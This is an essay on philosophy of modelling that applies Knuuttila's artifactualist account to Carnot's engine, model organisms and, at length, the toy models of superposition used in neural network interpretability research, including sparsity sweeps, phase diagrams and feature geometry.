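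Caloric does not exist, and an engine turns some of the heat it absorbs into work. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the argument around 1850. Suppose Carnot's engine absorbs 900 joules of heat, turns 300 into work and gives off 600, while the rival absorbs 900, turns 350 into work and gives off 550. Running Carnot's engine backward with 300 joules of the rival's work takes 600 joules of heat from the cold body and returns 900 to the hot one. Together, the engines would turn 50 joules of heat from the cold body into work and change nothing else. This would conserve energy, so physicists needed a new principle to rule it out, which became the second law of thermodynamics. On the absolute temperature scale, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot). For bodies at 450 and 300 kelvins, that share is one third, the same as for Carnot's engine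 in the example.

Carnot's engine fits Knuuttila's account well. He designed it around a question and found the answer by manipulating the engine on paper, first reversing it and then coupling it to a rival engine. Carnot had used words and a sketch of the cylinder, but in 1834 Émile Clapeyron helped Carnot's successors by changing the mode. He drew the four steps as a closed loop on a graph of pressure against volume, where the area inside the loop is the work.

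DEKI can easily describe how engineers use the result, with a key that turns the ideal engine's efficiency into an upper limit for a real engine's. But nobody could have stated this key before Carnot built the model and worked out the argument. Knuuttila makes this general complaint about DEKI, that it "assumes too much to be known", since people often have to do a lot of modeling before they can say how a model's properties translate into a target's.

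Carnot's engine also shows a limit of her account. Carnot could not have discovered that caloric does not exist by running the engine forward and backward on paper. That discovery required experiments on heat and work, above all those of James Joule.

### Disagreements among artifactualists

Sanches de Oliveira thinks Knuuttila concedes too much. In *Making Artifactualism Leaner and Meaner*, he observes that existing artifactual accounts still treat models as representational tools, and he argues for a version without any representational assumptions. People can explain why a hammer drives nails by pointing to its weight, its hardness and the way a carpenter swings it, without asking what the hammer represents. He thinks philosophers can explain the success of models in the same way.

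This suits some models better than others. A biologist who practices a technique on fruit flies is using them much as an apprentice practices on scrap wood. Volterra's equations are harder to explain without internal representation. If x did not mean a number of prey, the change from 50 to 70 would be only arithmetic and would not answer any question about fishing. Sanches de Oliveira could reply that x gets its meaning from what ecologists do with the equations. That would bring him close to Knuuttila, who already holds that meaning depends on practice and context.

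Martín-Villuendas (2026), in *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*, develops another version of Knuuttila's account by combining it with John Dewey's pragmatist idea that inquiry begins when people meet a situation their habits cannot handle and ends when they have made sense of it. He defines an artifact as a stable arrangement, material or theoretical, whose parts someone has selected to clear up such a situation. It does not have to be built from scratch, so a living animal can qualify, provided a researcher sees what it offers and knows how to work with it.

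Martín-Villuendas examines how biologists choose their organisms. They use standard model organisms, such as the fruit fly, because they expect the results to apply to many species. They choose *experimental* model organisms to suit a particular question. The physiologist August Krogh, for example, studied gas exchange in frogs because their skin is unusually permeable. Martín-Villuendas argues that experimental model organisms are better for testing ideas that challenge an established framework. His main example is a proposed form of inheritance in which signals from the environment cause offspring to develop an adaptive trait again, although the egg and sperm need not carry any mark for it. He cites as relevant evidence a study by Thorson and colleagues of freshwater snails that reproduce asexually and have little genetic variation. Snails from different habitats differed in the chemical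 marks on their DNA and in the shape of their shells, which seemed to suit the speed of the water.

He claims that the representational view discourages such research, because researchers can only represent a target they can already specify clearly. This is doubtful, because a model can denote something nobody understands yet, just as doctors can name a disease before they know its cause. His advice to pick organisms with the features relevant to the question also resembles exemplification in the DEKI account. His argument is stronger against the view that an organism must be *similar* to a known target, since researchers cannot judge similarity to a mechanism they have not found.

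### Whether the account is too general

Knuuttila's account describes parsers, equations, snails and heat engines all as tools for answering questions, which may be too broad to be informative. She counts this breadth as an advantage, and in a passage of her 2024 review that Sartori quotes, she praises the account for "its ability to cover many different types of models and modeling practices". Sartori objects that it gives philosophers few ways to distinguish different uses of models. To contrast it with DEKI, he takes five uses that people have called non-representational and checks which of DEKI's four conditions each one meets.

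| Use | Example | Does the model represent a target under DEKI? | What users get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | A very simple hydraulic model that precedes models of real pumps | No | Clearer concepts for later models |
| Model of a theory | An invented economy that follows a theory's assumptions | Not unless a key turns its results into claims about what could happen | Consequences of the theory |
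| Design | A plan for a bridge | Not until the bridge exists | Instructions for building |
| Preparative experimentation | Fruit flies on which biologists develop a genetic technique for use in mice | No | Practical skill |
| Measurement | Water fleas that indicate how toxic a pond is | Yes | A value for the target |

Like litmus paper, the water fleas count as a representation because people use a key to interpret them. A biologist uses the key to translate the fleas' condition into a level of toxicity.

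Knuuttila's 2020 chapter arranges models by how much their material medium matters, from mathematical models through computer simulations and physical models to living systems. This ordering doesn't distinguish between different uses of a model. An ecologist can use the same equations on the same computer to forecast next year's catch or to find out whether two species could ever produce population cycles. Knuuttila also mentions purposes such as explanation, prediction and teaching, but doesn't say how their standards differ.

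DEKI's four conditions also fail to distinguish some kinds of model. A preliminary model and a model of a theory both exemplify properties without denoting a target, so Sartori has to separate them by what each one is for.

Knuuttila could sort uses of models by the kind of question they are meant to answer. Researchers use a towing tank or a water flea to answer "how much?", so a wrong number counts against the model. Volterra asked whether an interaction *could* produce cycles, so a sea in which fish numbers stay constant would not refute his answer. Builders use a plan for a bridge to answer "how do we build it?", and the plan fails if the bridge falls down. Knuuttila has not developed her account this way, so Sartori's objection holds against the account as it stands, but she could use the idea of a question-answering device to answer it.

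Sorting by question also separates two uses of the network with five features. Elhage and colleagues can use it to test directly whether a trained network can store more features than it has dimensions, because it is itself a trained network. To find out whether a particular language model does so, researchers also need evidence about that model.

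## Building a small superposition network

Elhage and colleagues built their small network to find out whether a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Interpretability researchers had already proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of it in any network. If no network could represent features this way, researchers could dismiss the explanation.

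The design starts from an imaginary network so large that every feature has its own neuron. The activations of its n neurons form a list of numbers, x. The small network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct x from h:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i, written Wᵢ, is the arrow for feature i. Multiplying x by W adds up the arrows of the active features. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying h by Wᵀ reads all the features back at once. The full network is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is the list of biases.

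Each input xᵢ is zero with probability S. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Training lowers the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and added up over all features and inputs.

The researchers choose n, m, S and the importances, and training sets W and b. With five features and two hidden units, W has ten weights and b has five biases, so training sets only fifteen numbers. The equations don't require the five arrows to form a pentagon, or the network to keep more than two features.

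### Inputs with known features

Since nobody has a list of the features in a real network, Elhage and colleagues made up their inputs and gave them three properties that they think real features have. Real features seem to be sparse, since most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. There also seem to be more features than neurons. A language model could benefit from a feature for every person ever mentioned in writing. Finally, some features matter more than others. In a network that identifies dog breeds, a feature for floppy ears is more useful than most others.

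Researchers know what the features are only because they defined them. When training produces a pentagon, they can match each arrow to its feature because each column of W corresponds to the input with the same number, so column 3 belongs to input 3. Elhage and colleagues say this is why they can study their networks at all: "we do know what the features are".

Other researchers now use the network to check their methods. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tried to split a trained network's weights into separate mechanisms. In this network they expected one mechanism per feature, consisting of that feature's column of W, so they could compare their method's output with a known answer. That answer is a little less certain than the list of features, which the builders specified, because it comes from reasoning about how the trained network works.

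The meaning of the numbers also depends on the people using them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the same equations can be read in two ways. The original reading is that the network stores features and retrieves them. The network can also be read as performing a very simple computation, copying each input to its own output, with all the copying circuits squeezed into a small space. Under this second reading, the entries of WᵀW represent connections between features, and most of those off the diagonal are unwanted. The meaning changes while every weight stays the same, which is what Knuuttila means by internal representation.

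Making up the inputs also limits what researchers can learn from the network. Because h = Wx, every feature has a direction from the start, so the network cannot provide evidence that features in language models are directions. The inputs are independent, whereas words and ideas in real text tend to occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always appear together, training gave them orthogonal arrows if there was room. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite arrows. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) keeps the small network but replaces the random inputs with records of which common words appear in each of about 1.6 million passages of text, so the features are still known but their correlations are realistic.

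### Weights, biases and the output ReLU

The network uses a single matrix, W, to compress x and to reconstruct it. With two matrices, a feature could have one arrow for writing and another for reading, and it would be unclear which was the feature's direction. Researchers can see nearly everything about the single-matrix network in WᵀW, a table with a row and a column for each feature. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's arrow, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The other entries are dot products between different features' arrows, so they show interference. The disadvantage of using one matrix is that the table has to be symmetric, so if feature 1 disturbs feature 3, feature 3 disturbs feature 1 just as much.

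The bias has two uses. If the network drops a feature, the best constant output for it is the feature's average value, which is 0.05 when S is 0.9, and a positive bias provides that value. If features share dimensions, a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference, as it does in the pentagon. But each bias is the same for every input, so the network cannot filter more strongly when many features are active.

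Importance weights let researchers see which features a network leaves out when it can't represent them all. In one experiment with 20 features and five hidden units, the importance of feature i was 0.7ⁱ, so an error on the first feature counted almost 900 times as much as the same error on the last. In a real network, a feature's importance depends on what later layers do with it, and that can change during training. In the toy model, importance is a fixed number that stands in for the rest of the network. Some later work drops the weights, including *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives every feature equal importance.

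Superposition depends most on the output ReLU. Suppose a network has two features, one hidden unit and no bias. It can use the unit for feature 1 alone, with weights 1 and 0, or represent both features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. The table shows the total squared error when every active feature has the value 1.

| Weights | Output | Only feature 1 on | Only feature 2 on | Both on |
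|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | With or without ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | Without ReLU | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and −1 | With ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without ReLU, opposite arrows never do better than dropping feature 2, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version of their network for comparison, and it always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest. ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative reading to zero, so opposite arrows cause errors only when both features are on. *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive version of the network that runs in a browser, lets readers switch between linear and ReLU outputs.

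Elhage and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that real networks also apply a nonlinear function when they compute with their features. That is a reason to include a nonlinear function, but not the ReLU in particular. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated many of the experiments and reported in a comment published with the paper that the conditions for superposition look quite different with other nonlinear functions.

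### A constraint that training got around

This design cannot explain why some neurons respond to one feature and others to several. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so nothing distinguishes the axes of its units from any other directions. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every dot product, and therefore the output, unchanged. Researchers can study how the arrows lie relative to one another, but not whether a feature has its own neuron.

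Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained the new network on the same data. This partly worked. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron responded to a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When they were active at most 4 percent of the time, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. These small networks were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each result they showed and picked the one with the lowest loss.

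But the network was flawed because copying an input does not require a hidden ReLU. When the hidden neurons had biases, training made them all positive. For example, if a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, a bias of 1 shifts the range to between 0 and 2, where ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer can subtract the 1. Removing the hidden biases did not solve the problem, because with enough features the average of many of them is roughly constant and can serve as a bias. The ReLU mattered only when the network could not avoid it, which Elhage and colleagues call "a significant mark against studying this toy model".

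Constrained design works differently here than in Knuuttila's example of Volterra's equations, where prey multiply at the rate Volterra wrote down. Researchers can build a constraint into a neural network's architecture, but training will settle on any weights that lower the loss, including weights that make the constraint irrelevant. Elhage and colleagues learned this by working on the model itself, without comparing it to a language model.

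### Computing absolute values

They fixed the problem by changing the task. Inputs could now be negative, with nonzero values between −1 and 1, and the correct output for each feature was its absolute value. No linear function computes an absolute value, but two ReLU neurons can, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is −0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6. The new network also has separate matrices for its two layers:

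h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, training produced the expected solution, with two neurons for each feature. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with n = 100 features and m = 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 absolute values at two neurons each. The importance of feature i was 0.8ⁱ. When features were active 30 percent of the time or more, each neuron still responded to a single feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons also responded slightly to others. At 3 percent, a few neurons each responded to many unimportant features, and at 0.1 percent every neuron was highly polysemantic.

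The researchers also traced how one network with a little superposition divided its computation among its neurons. They describe a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. In a simple example, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and passes the result to output 1 with a weight of ½ and to output 2 with a weight of 2.

- If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, the neuron's activation is ½. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives an unwanted ¼.
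- If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the activation is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives an unwanted 4.

A different neuron, active when x₁ is positive, removes the large error by subtracting at least 4 from output 2. The output ReLU then turns any negative result into zero. The arrangement therefore produces large errors only when both features are active. The first network could not have learned this pattern because its single matrix makes interference equal in both directions.

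The experiment shows that training can produce a layer that computes, at least approximately, more nonlinear functions than its neurons could separately. Shi and colleagues add that it establishes the mechanism only in the network the researchers inspected. It also doesn't measure how much extra computation superposition makes possible. Making the features sparser changes the task, so the losses at different sparsity levels are not comparable.

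The inputs were also easier to work with than those inside a language model. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies small networks that detect pairs of active features, separates the difficulty of having too few neurons for the number of functions from the difficulty of receiving features that already overlap. The absolute-value network has only the first difficulty, because each of its 100 features arrives as a separate number. If language models store features in superposition, their layers have to deal with both.

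Because the correct computation is known, Olah (2025) could also use the task in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to test transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer of another network in a more readable form. He gave the original layer enough neurons to compute absolute values exactly, and made one input appear in 5 percent of the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned a special unit for that input, although the original layer had no such unit. In a language model, this error would have been hard to recognize.

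### Squared error is also a choice

Later experiments on a similar task show how much the loss function can matter. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only 50 neurons to compute ReLU for each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which suggested that it was using the same neurons for multiple features.

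Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The network had a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons and slightly mixed them, so the neurons were also learning to correct for this mixing. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their networks had no biases, but when features were often active, training again produced an imitation bias by averaging over many features.

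In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the extra connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network learned only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 of them.

Arithmetic shows why the exponent could have this effect. Suppose a network can make an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring one feature gives the lower loss. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so sharing gives the lower loss.

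These results are consistent with the absolute-value experiment, in which neurons shared features under squared error. Asymmetric superposition relies on an output ReLU, which that network had and the later one lacked. The results show that whether a network computes in superposition can depend on a seemingly routine choice.

### Knowledge and convenience in the design

Knuuttila's idea of constrained construction fits this work well. The builders started from a question, left out whatever they did not need to answer it, and changed the task when it no longer helped answer the question. As she would expect, they also drew on existing knowledge of real networks for several of their choices, including the sparse features, the shortage of dimensions, the unequal importances and the nonlinear function.

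However, this knowledge is only qualitative. Elhage and colleagues say they would like to estimate the sparsity and importance of features in real networks. Researchers therefore choose a setting such as S = 0.9 without having measured it in a language model. Unlike such settings, the assumption that each feature has a direction is a hypothesis about real networks. Some evidence supports it, and researchers build the small network as if it were true.

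Elhage and colleagues made other choices mainly for convenience. They call the uniform distribution of feature values arbitrary and say an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural. They usually gave all features the same sparsity because this left fewer variables to consider. They picked 100 features and 40 neurons so the weights would be easy to plot. Two hidden units make it easy to draw arrows on a page, but networks with two were much harder to train than networks with three. For some of those drawings, the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result, which may not be typical.

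A design choice made for convenience can still affect the findings. Using one matrix made the results easier to read, but it also ruled out asymmetric superposition. This supports Knuuttila's claim that no means of representation is transparent, but it does not help builders predict which convenient choices are harmless. In this case, researchers found out by building versions of the network without those choices.

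Defenders of the representational view can also point to the design. Elhage and colleagues made their features sparse because they believe features in real networks are sparse, which is a claim about the target. Knuuttila can accept this as an example of built-in knowledge. But if that belief were false, researchers would have much less reason to look for superposition in language models, even though the small network would still show that it is possible.

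## Sweeping sparsity, importance and dimension

Training a small network takes only minutes, so researchers can run sweeps, in which they train many networks while changing one or two settings step by step and record what each network learns. The settings that matter most are how often features are active, how important each feature is, and how many hidden units the features share. In the smallest case, with two features and one hidden unit, researchers can work out in advance roughly what the network should learn.

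### Two features in one dimension

Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, where I is at most 1. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. Active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each feature's average over all inputs is p/2, and the average of its square is p/3.

The network can ignore feature 2 by using weights of 1 and 0. Output 1 is then always correct. The bias sets output 2 to the feature's average, p/2, and the squared error that remains is the variance of feature 2, p/3 − (p/2)². Multiplying by the importance gives:

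Loss from ignoring feature 2 = I(p/3 − p²/4)

The network can also store the features as opposites, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden unit's activation is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. When the features have the values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3. In general, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so:

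Loss from storing opposites = (1 + I)p²/6

The two losses are equal when I/3 = p(5I + 2)/12, which gives:

p = 4I/(5I + 2)

Storing two features as opposites gives the lower loss when the probability p that a feature is active is below a threshold. The threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, for equally important features, and falls to 0.16 if feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1. The table gives the losses for equal importance.

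| p | Ignoring feature 2 | Storing opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Ignoring feature 2 causes an error whenever it is active, with probability p, while storing the two features as opposites causes an error only when both are active, with probability p². As p shrinks, p² shrinks faster, so storing them as opposites eventually causes less error, however unimportant feature 2 is.

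This advantage depends on the ReLU. With a linear output and the best biases, opposites cost (1 + I)(p/3 − p²/4), which is more than ignoring feature 2 at every p. Smaller weights do not help either. If a and c are the squares of the two weights, the loss of a linear network is (p/3 − p²/4) multiplied by

(1 − a)² + I(1 − c)² + (1 + I)ac

This expression is never less than I, its value when the network ignores feature 2. Elhage and colleagues give a general version of the formula. They call the last term interference and the first two terms feature benefit, because the first two fall as the network represents each feature more fully. In a linear network, the interference from storing an extra feature is always at least as large as the benefit.

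Without the bias, the loss from ignoring feature 2 is Ip/3, and the crossing moves to p = 2I/(1 + I). For equally important features this is p = 1, which suggests that a network without biases should store them as opposites however often they are active.

However, these calculations compare fixed weights, and training can settle on others. If both weights are 1/√2, each output is the average of the two features. For equally important features and no bias, the expected loss is then p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than for either alternative when p is above 4/7. Tom McGrath of Google DeepMind found this arrangement by exactly solving the two-feature network without biases. He called it the "confused feature" regime in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized it could be a solution for uncorrelated features.

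### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with two features and one hidden unit across a grid of settings. They varied p from 1 down to 0.01, and the importance of feature 2 from a tenth to ten times that of feature 1. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They colored the point according to whether the networks ignored feature 2, stored it as the opposite of feature 1, or dedicated the hidden unit to it. This kind of map is called a phase diagram, after the charts that show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam.

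Elhage and colleagues made a second map by calculating which of three fixed arrangements has the lowest loss. Both maps have sharp boundaries. In the calculation above, the best weight for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1 as p falls past the crossing. They call any such discontinuous change a phase change.

The trained map is blurry around the point where the three regions meet. McGrath's exact solution explains why. The best weights there change gradually with sparsity instead of matching one of the three fixed arrangements. He also found settings where the loss has two separate minima. Training can end in either, and sometimes the better one is harder to reach.

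For three features and two hidden units, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the third feature and compared four fixed arrangements. The network can ignore the third feature, ignore one of the others, pair the third with one of the others as opposites, or pair the other two as opposites and give the third its own dimension. The resulting map also has sharp boundaries.

They left out a fifth arrangement, in which the three arrows form an equilateral triangle. If the features are equally important and rarely active, and the arrows have length 1, the triangle's loss is about 3p²/8. The loss is about p²/3 when two arrows point in opposite directions and the third has its own dimension, so leaving out the triangle probably makes little difference in that part of the map.

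### Twenty features in five dimensions

With more features, researchers cannot list every arrangement in advance. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five hidden units on 20 features of decreasing importance, at several levels of sparsity. For each feature, they recorded the length of its arrow and the total squared overlap of the other arrows with its direction. If this total is zero, the feature has a dimension to itself, and if it is 1 or more, other features can together produce as strong a reading as the feature itself.

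When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features in five orthogonal directions. The linear version did this at every sparsity. As features were active less often, the less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important kept their own dimensions. At the highest sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others. Networks with 80 features and 20 hidden units showed much the same pattern.

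Elhage and colleagues explain this sequence by sorting inputs according to how many features are active. With five features, each active 5 percent of the time, 77 percent of inputs have no active features, 20 percent have one, and only 2 percent have two or more. So when features are rare, the loss depends mostly on inputs with one active feature.

On those inputs, ReLU removes all negative interference, so only positive dot products cause errors. A negative bias can cancel small ones, as in the pentagon, but it also weakens the feature's own output, so the network must lengthen the arrow to compensate. Opposite pairs need no such correction, which helps explain why they appear before more crowded arrangements.

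### Plateaus and polygons

Elhage and colleagues next made all features equally important, so only sparsity varied. They used 400 features and 30 hidden units. To estimate how many features each network represented, they added up the squared lengths of all the features' arrows. A represented feature contributes about 1 to this total and an ignored one about 0. Dividing 30 by the total gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

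Elhage and colleagues found that the number of dimensions per feature was "sticky" at 1 and 1/2, rather than falling smoothly as features became sparser and the network fit more of them in. At 1/2, the network represents 60 features in 30 pairs of opposites, and it keeps this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

The reason may be geometric. In m dimensions, at most 2m vectors can all have zero or negative dot products with one another, and m pairs of opposite vectors reach that limit. A network with 30 hidden units can therefore store up to 60 features without interference on inputs with one active feature. Storing more requires some positive dot products, which is worthwhile only when the features are even rarer.

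The average conceals differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of feature i's arrow. In the denominator, Ŵᵢ is the same arrow rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i. The result is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies.

For two opposite arrows of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has half a dimension. For a regular pentagon, the dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares add to 2.5, so each feature has 1/2.5, or two fifths, of a dimension. Together, the five features use exactly the two dimensions available.

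Plotting this number for every feature in every network revealed more structure than the average had. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape.

| Shape formed by the arrows' tips | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pair of opposites | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
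| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves as they repel one another. Five electrons, for example, form a triangle around the equator with one more at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the 3/5 that each feature would have if five shared this shape's three dimensions equally. The triangle lies in a plane and the poles lie on a line perpendicular to it, so the two groups do not interfere. The three features in the triangle have a dimensionality of 2/3 each and the two at the poles have 1/2 each, which adds up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

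A network with 30 hidden units seems to divide its space into many small groups, each with only a few features that can interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly peculiar to their network.

### Dividing up a budget

The polygons show where features end up but not why so many have a dimensionality of exactly 0 or 1. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) explain this by treating dimensions as a limited resource shared among features. They call a feature's dimensionality its capacity, which can range from 0 to 1. The total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of hidden dimensions.

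The best way to divide limited capacity among features depends on whether returns are diminishing or increasing. If returns are diminishing, each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last, and the best division makes a little more capacity equally useful to every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first increment would help it less than this shared level, and a whole dimension if even the last increment helps it more. If returns are increasing, splitting a dimension is never worthwhile, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

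Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network with a different task, computing a weighted sum of its squared features. Whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. Sharing occurs only if the kurtosis is above 3. If each feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6.

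For example, suppose a network has three neurons to represent six features, each active 10 percent of the time, which makes the kurtosis 18. Five of the features have importance 1. According to the formulas, the sixth gets a neuron's worth of capacity to itself if its importance is above about 2.1, and gets none if its importance is below about 0.18. Between those values, all six features share the three neurons.

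This network's phase diagram also has regions for ignored, shared and fully represented features. But capacity in the shared region changes smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas Elhage and colleagues' network has a large region where it stays close to 1/2. The shared features in the new network form one large group instead of many pairs and pentagons. The budget argument applies to both networks and explains why features in either can have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. The plateau near 1/2 depends on the particular network's task and design.

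### Uneven features

Features in a real network presumably differ in both frequency and importance. Elhage and colleagues tested how uneven frequency affects the pentagon arrangement by training networks with five equally important features and two hidden units. They kept four features active 5 percent of the time and varied the frequency of the fifth.

The other four features' arrows moved away from the fifth feature's arrow when that feature was more frequent than the others, and closer to it when it was rarer. Once the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon changed into two pairs of opposite arrows, and the network no longer represented the fifth feature.

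Two loss curves cross here too. Ignoring the fifth feature adds less loss the rarer it is, but keeping it crowds the other four, and that crowding adds about the same loss however rare the fifth becomes. Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of the pentagon and pair arrangements separately and confirmed that the curves cross where the best arrangement changes.

Correlation produces another kind of collapse. The researchers trained networks with six features in three pairs, where the two features in a pair were always active together but had independent values. When features were active less than about 5 percent of the time, the arrows formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As features became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another, each into a single direction representing the sum of its two features, and all three had merged by p = 0.25.

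### Which runs the researchers kept

Networks with two hidden units are hard to train because the training algorithm does not easily move from one shape to another. A network that starts close to two pairs of opposites can stay there even when a pentagon would have a lower loss. This is why Elhage and colleagues kept only the best of several runs in the pentagon experiment.

Keeping only the best run is suitable for finding which arrangement is best at a given sparsity, but less so for predicting what a network trained only once will contain. Elhage and colleagues say that when they chose the best of 1,000 networks with a hidden ReLU, typical networks were often similar to the best but less neatly organized. In the pentagon experiment, each loss curve represents one shape, and the discarded runs supplied the points where that shape was not the best.

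When a network represents six features in two dimensions, the arrangement it typically learns can be far from the best one. Elhage and colleagues remark in passing that networks will not arrange six independent features in a hexagon. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the extreme case in which exactly one feature is active on each input. They derived a formula for the loss and proved that several regular polygons, including the pentagon and the hexagon, are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero and training can therefore stall. The hexagon is clearly better, with a loss of 0.048 compared with 0.069 for a pentagon that ignores the sixth feature.

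In Chen and colleagues' experiments, networks that started near a square stayed on plateaus in the loss, then dropped suddenly to lower losses. Some became pentagons, but none was seen to go from a pentagon to a hexagon.

The researchers also used a method that samples weights according to how well they fit a set of training examples. With few examples, most of the samples were pentagons. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the 600 that their theory predicted. A pentagon leaves the sixth feature's arrow and bias partly free to vary, so many more settings of the weights produce one. When data are scarce, this outweighs the pentagon's higher loss.

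Neubauer and Assis followed this up with less sparse features, training networks with six features and two hidden units at a range of sparsities. They ran each setting 200 times from noisy squares and 200 times from a hexagon. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the best networks were hexagons, but networks that started from noisy squares rarely became hexagons. Many of those networks had features that got stuck with short arrows and large negative biases. If such a feature's output is zero on every input, small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, so training cannot reactivate it.

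Their active features always had the value 1, which makes a hexagon especially effective. If each arrow has length √2 and each output has a bias of −1, then when one feature is on, its own reading is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbors' readings are 1 − 1 = 0. The other readings are negative, and ReLU sets them to 0, so the network makes no error. If values could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as in Elhage and colleagues' inputs, the same network would turn a value of 0.5 into 0. The distribution of values therefore affects how well each shape works.

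At lower sparsities, the networks with the lowest losses formed a pentagon at 0.938, squares at 0.811, and triangles and squares at 0.671. At 0.892, pentagons and squares both did well, and losses varied more among networks of the same shape than between the two shapes. Keeping only the best run at that sparsity would wrongly suggest that one shape was clearly better.

### Ten thousand features

The networks above have at most a few dozen hidden units. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a study from September 2026, varies the width of much larger ones. Its main experiment has 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 are active on each input, so p is 0.005.

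When the hidden layer was narrow, training split the features into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Features in one group had arrows of about the same length, while the others' arrows had almost zero length. As the researchers widened the layer, the first group grew until it included every feature, which they call a transition from partial to full representation.

Even the narrowest networks represented more features than they had dimensions. This is because, as in the two-feature case, representing another feature as the opposite of an existing one removes an error proportional to p and adds one proportional to p², which is far smaller when p is 0.005.

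The transition has a similar explanation. Ignoring a feature adds the same loss at any layer width, but representing it adds less loss in a wider layer, because arrows overlap less when they have more dimensions to spread out in. If E is the average number of active features and n is the total, the study's theory puts the transition at a width of roughly E log(n/E), up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265. The trained networks with 350 or more hidden units represented all 10,000 features, or up to about 29 features per dimension.

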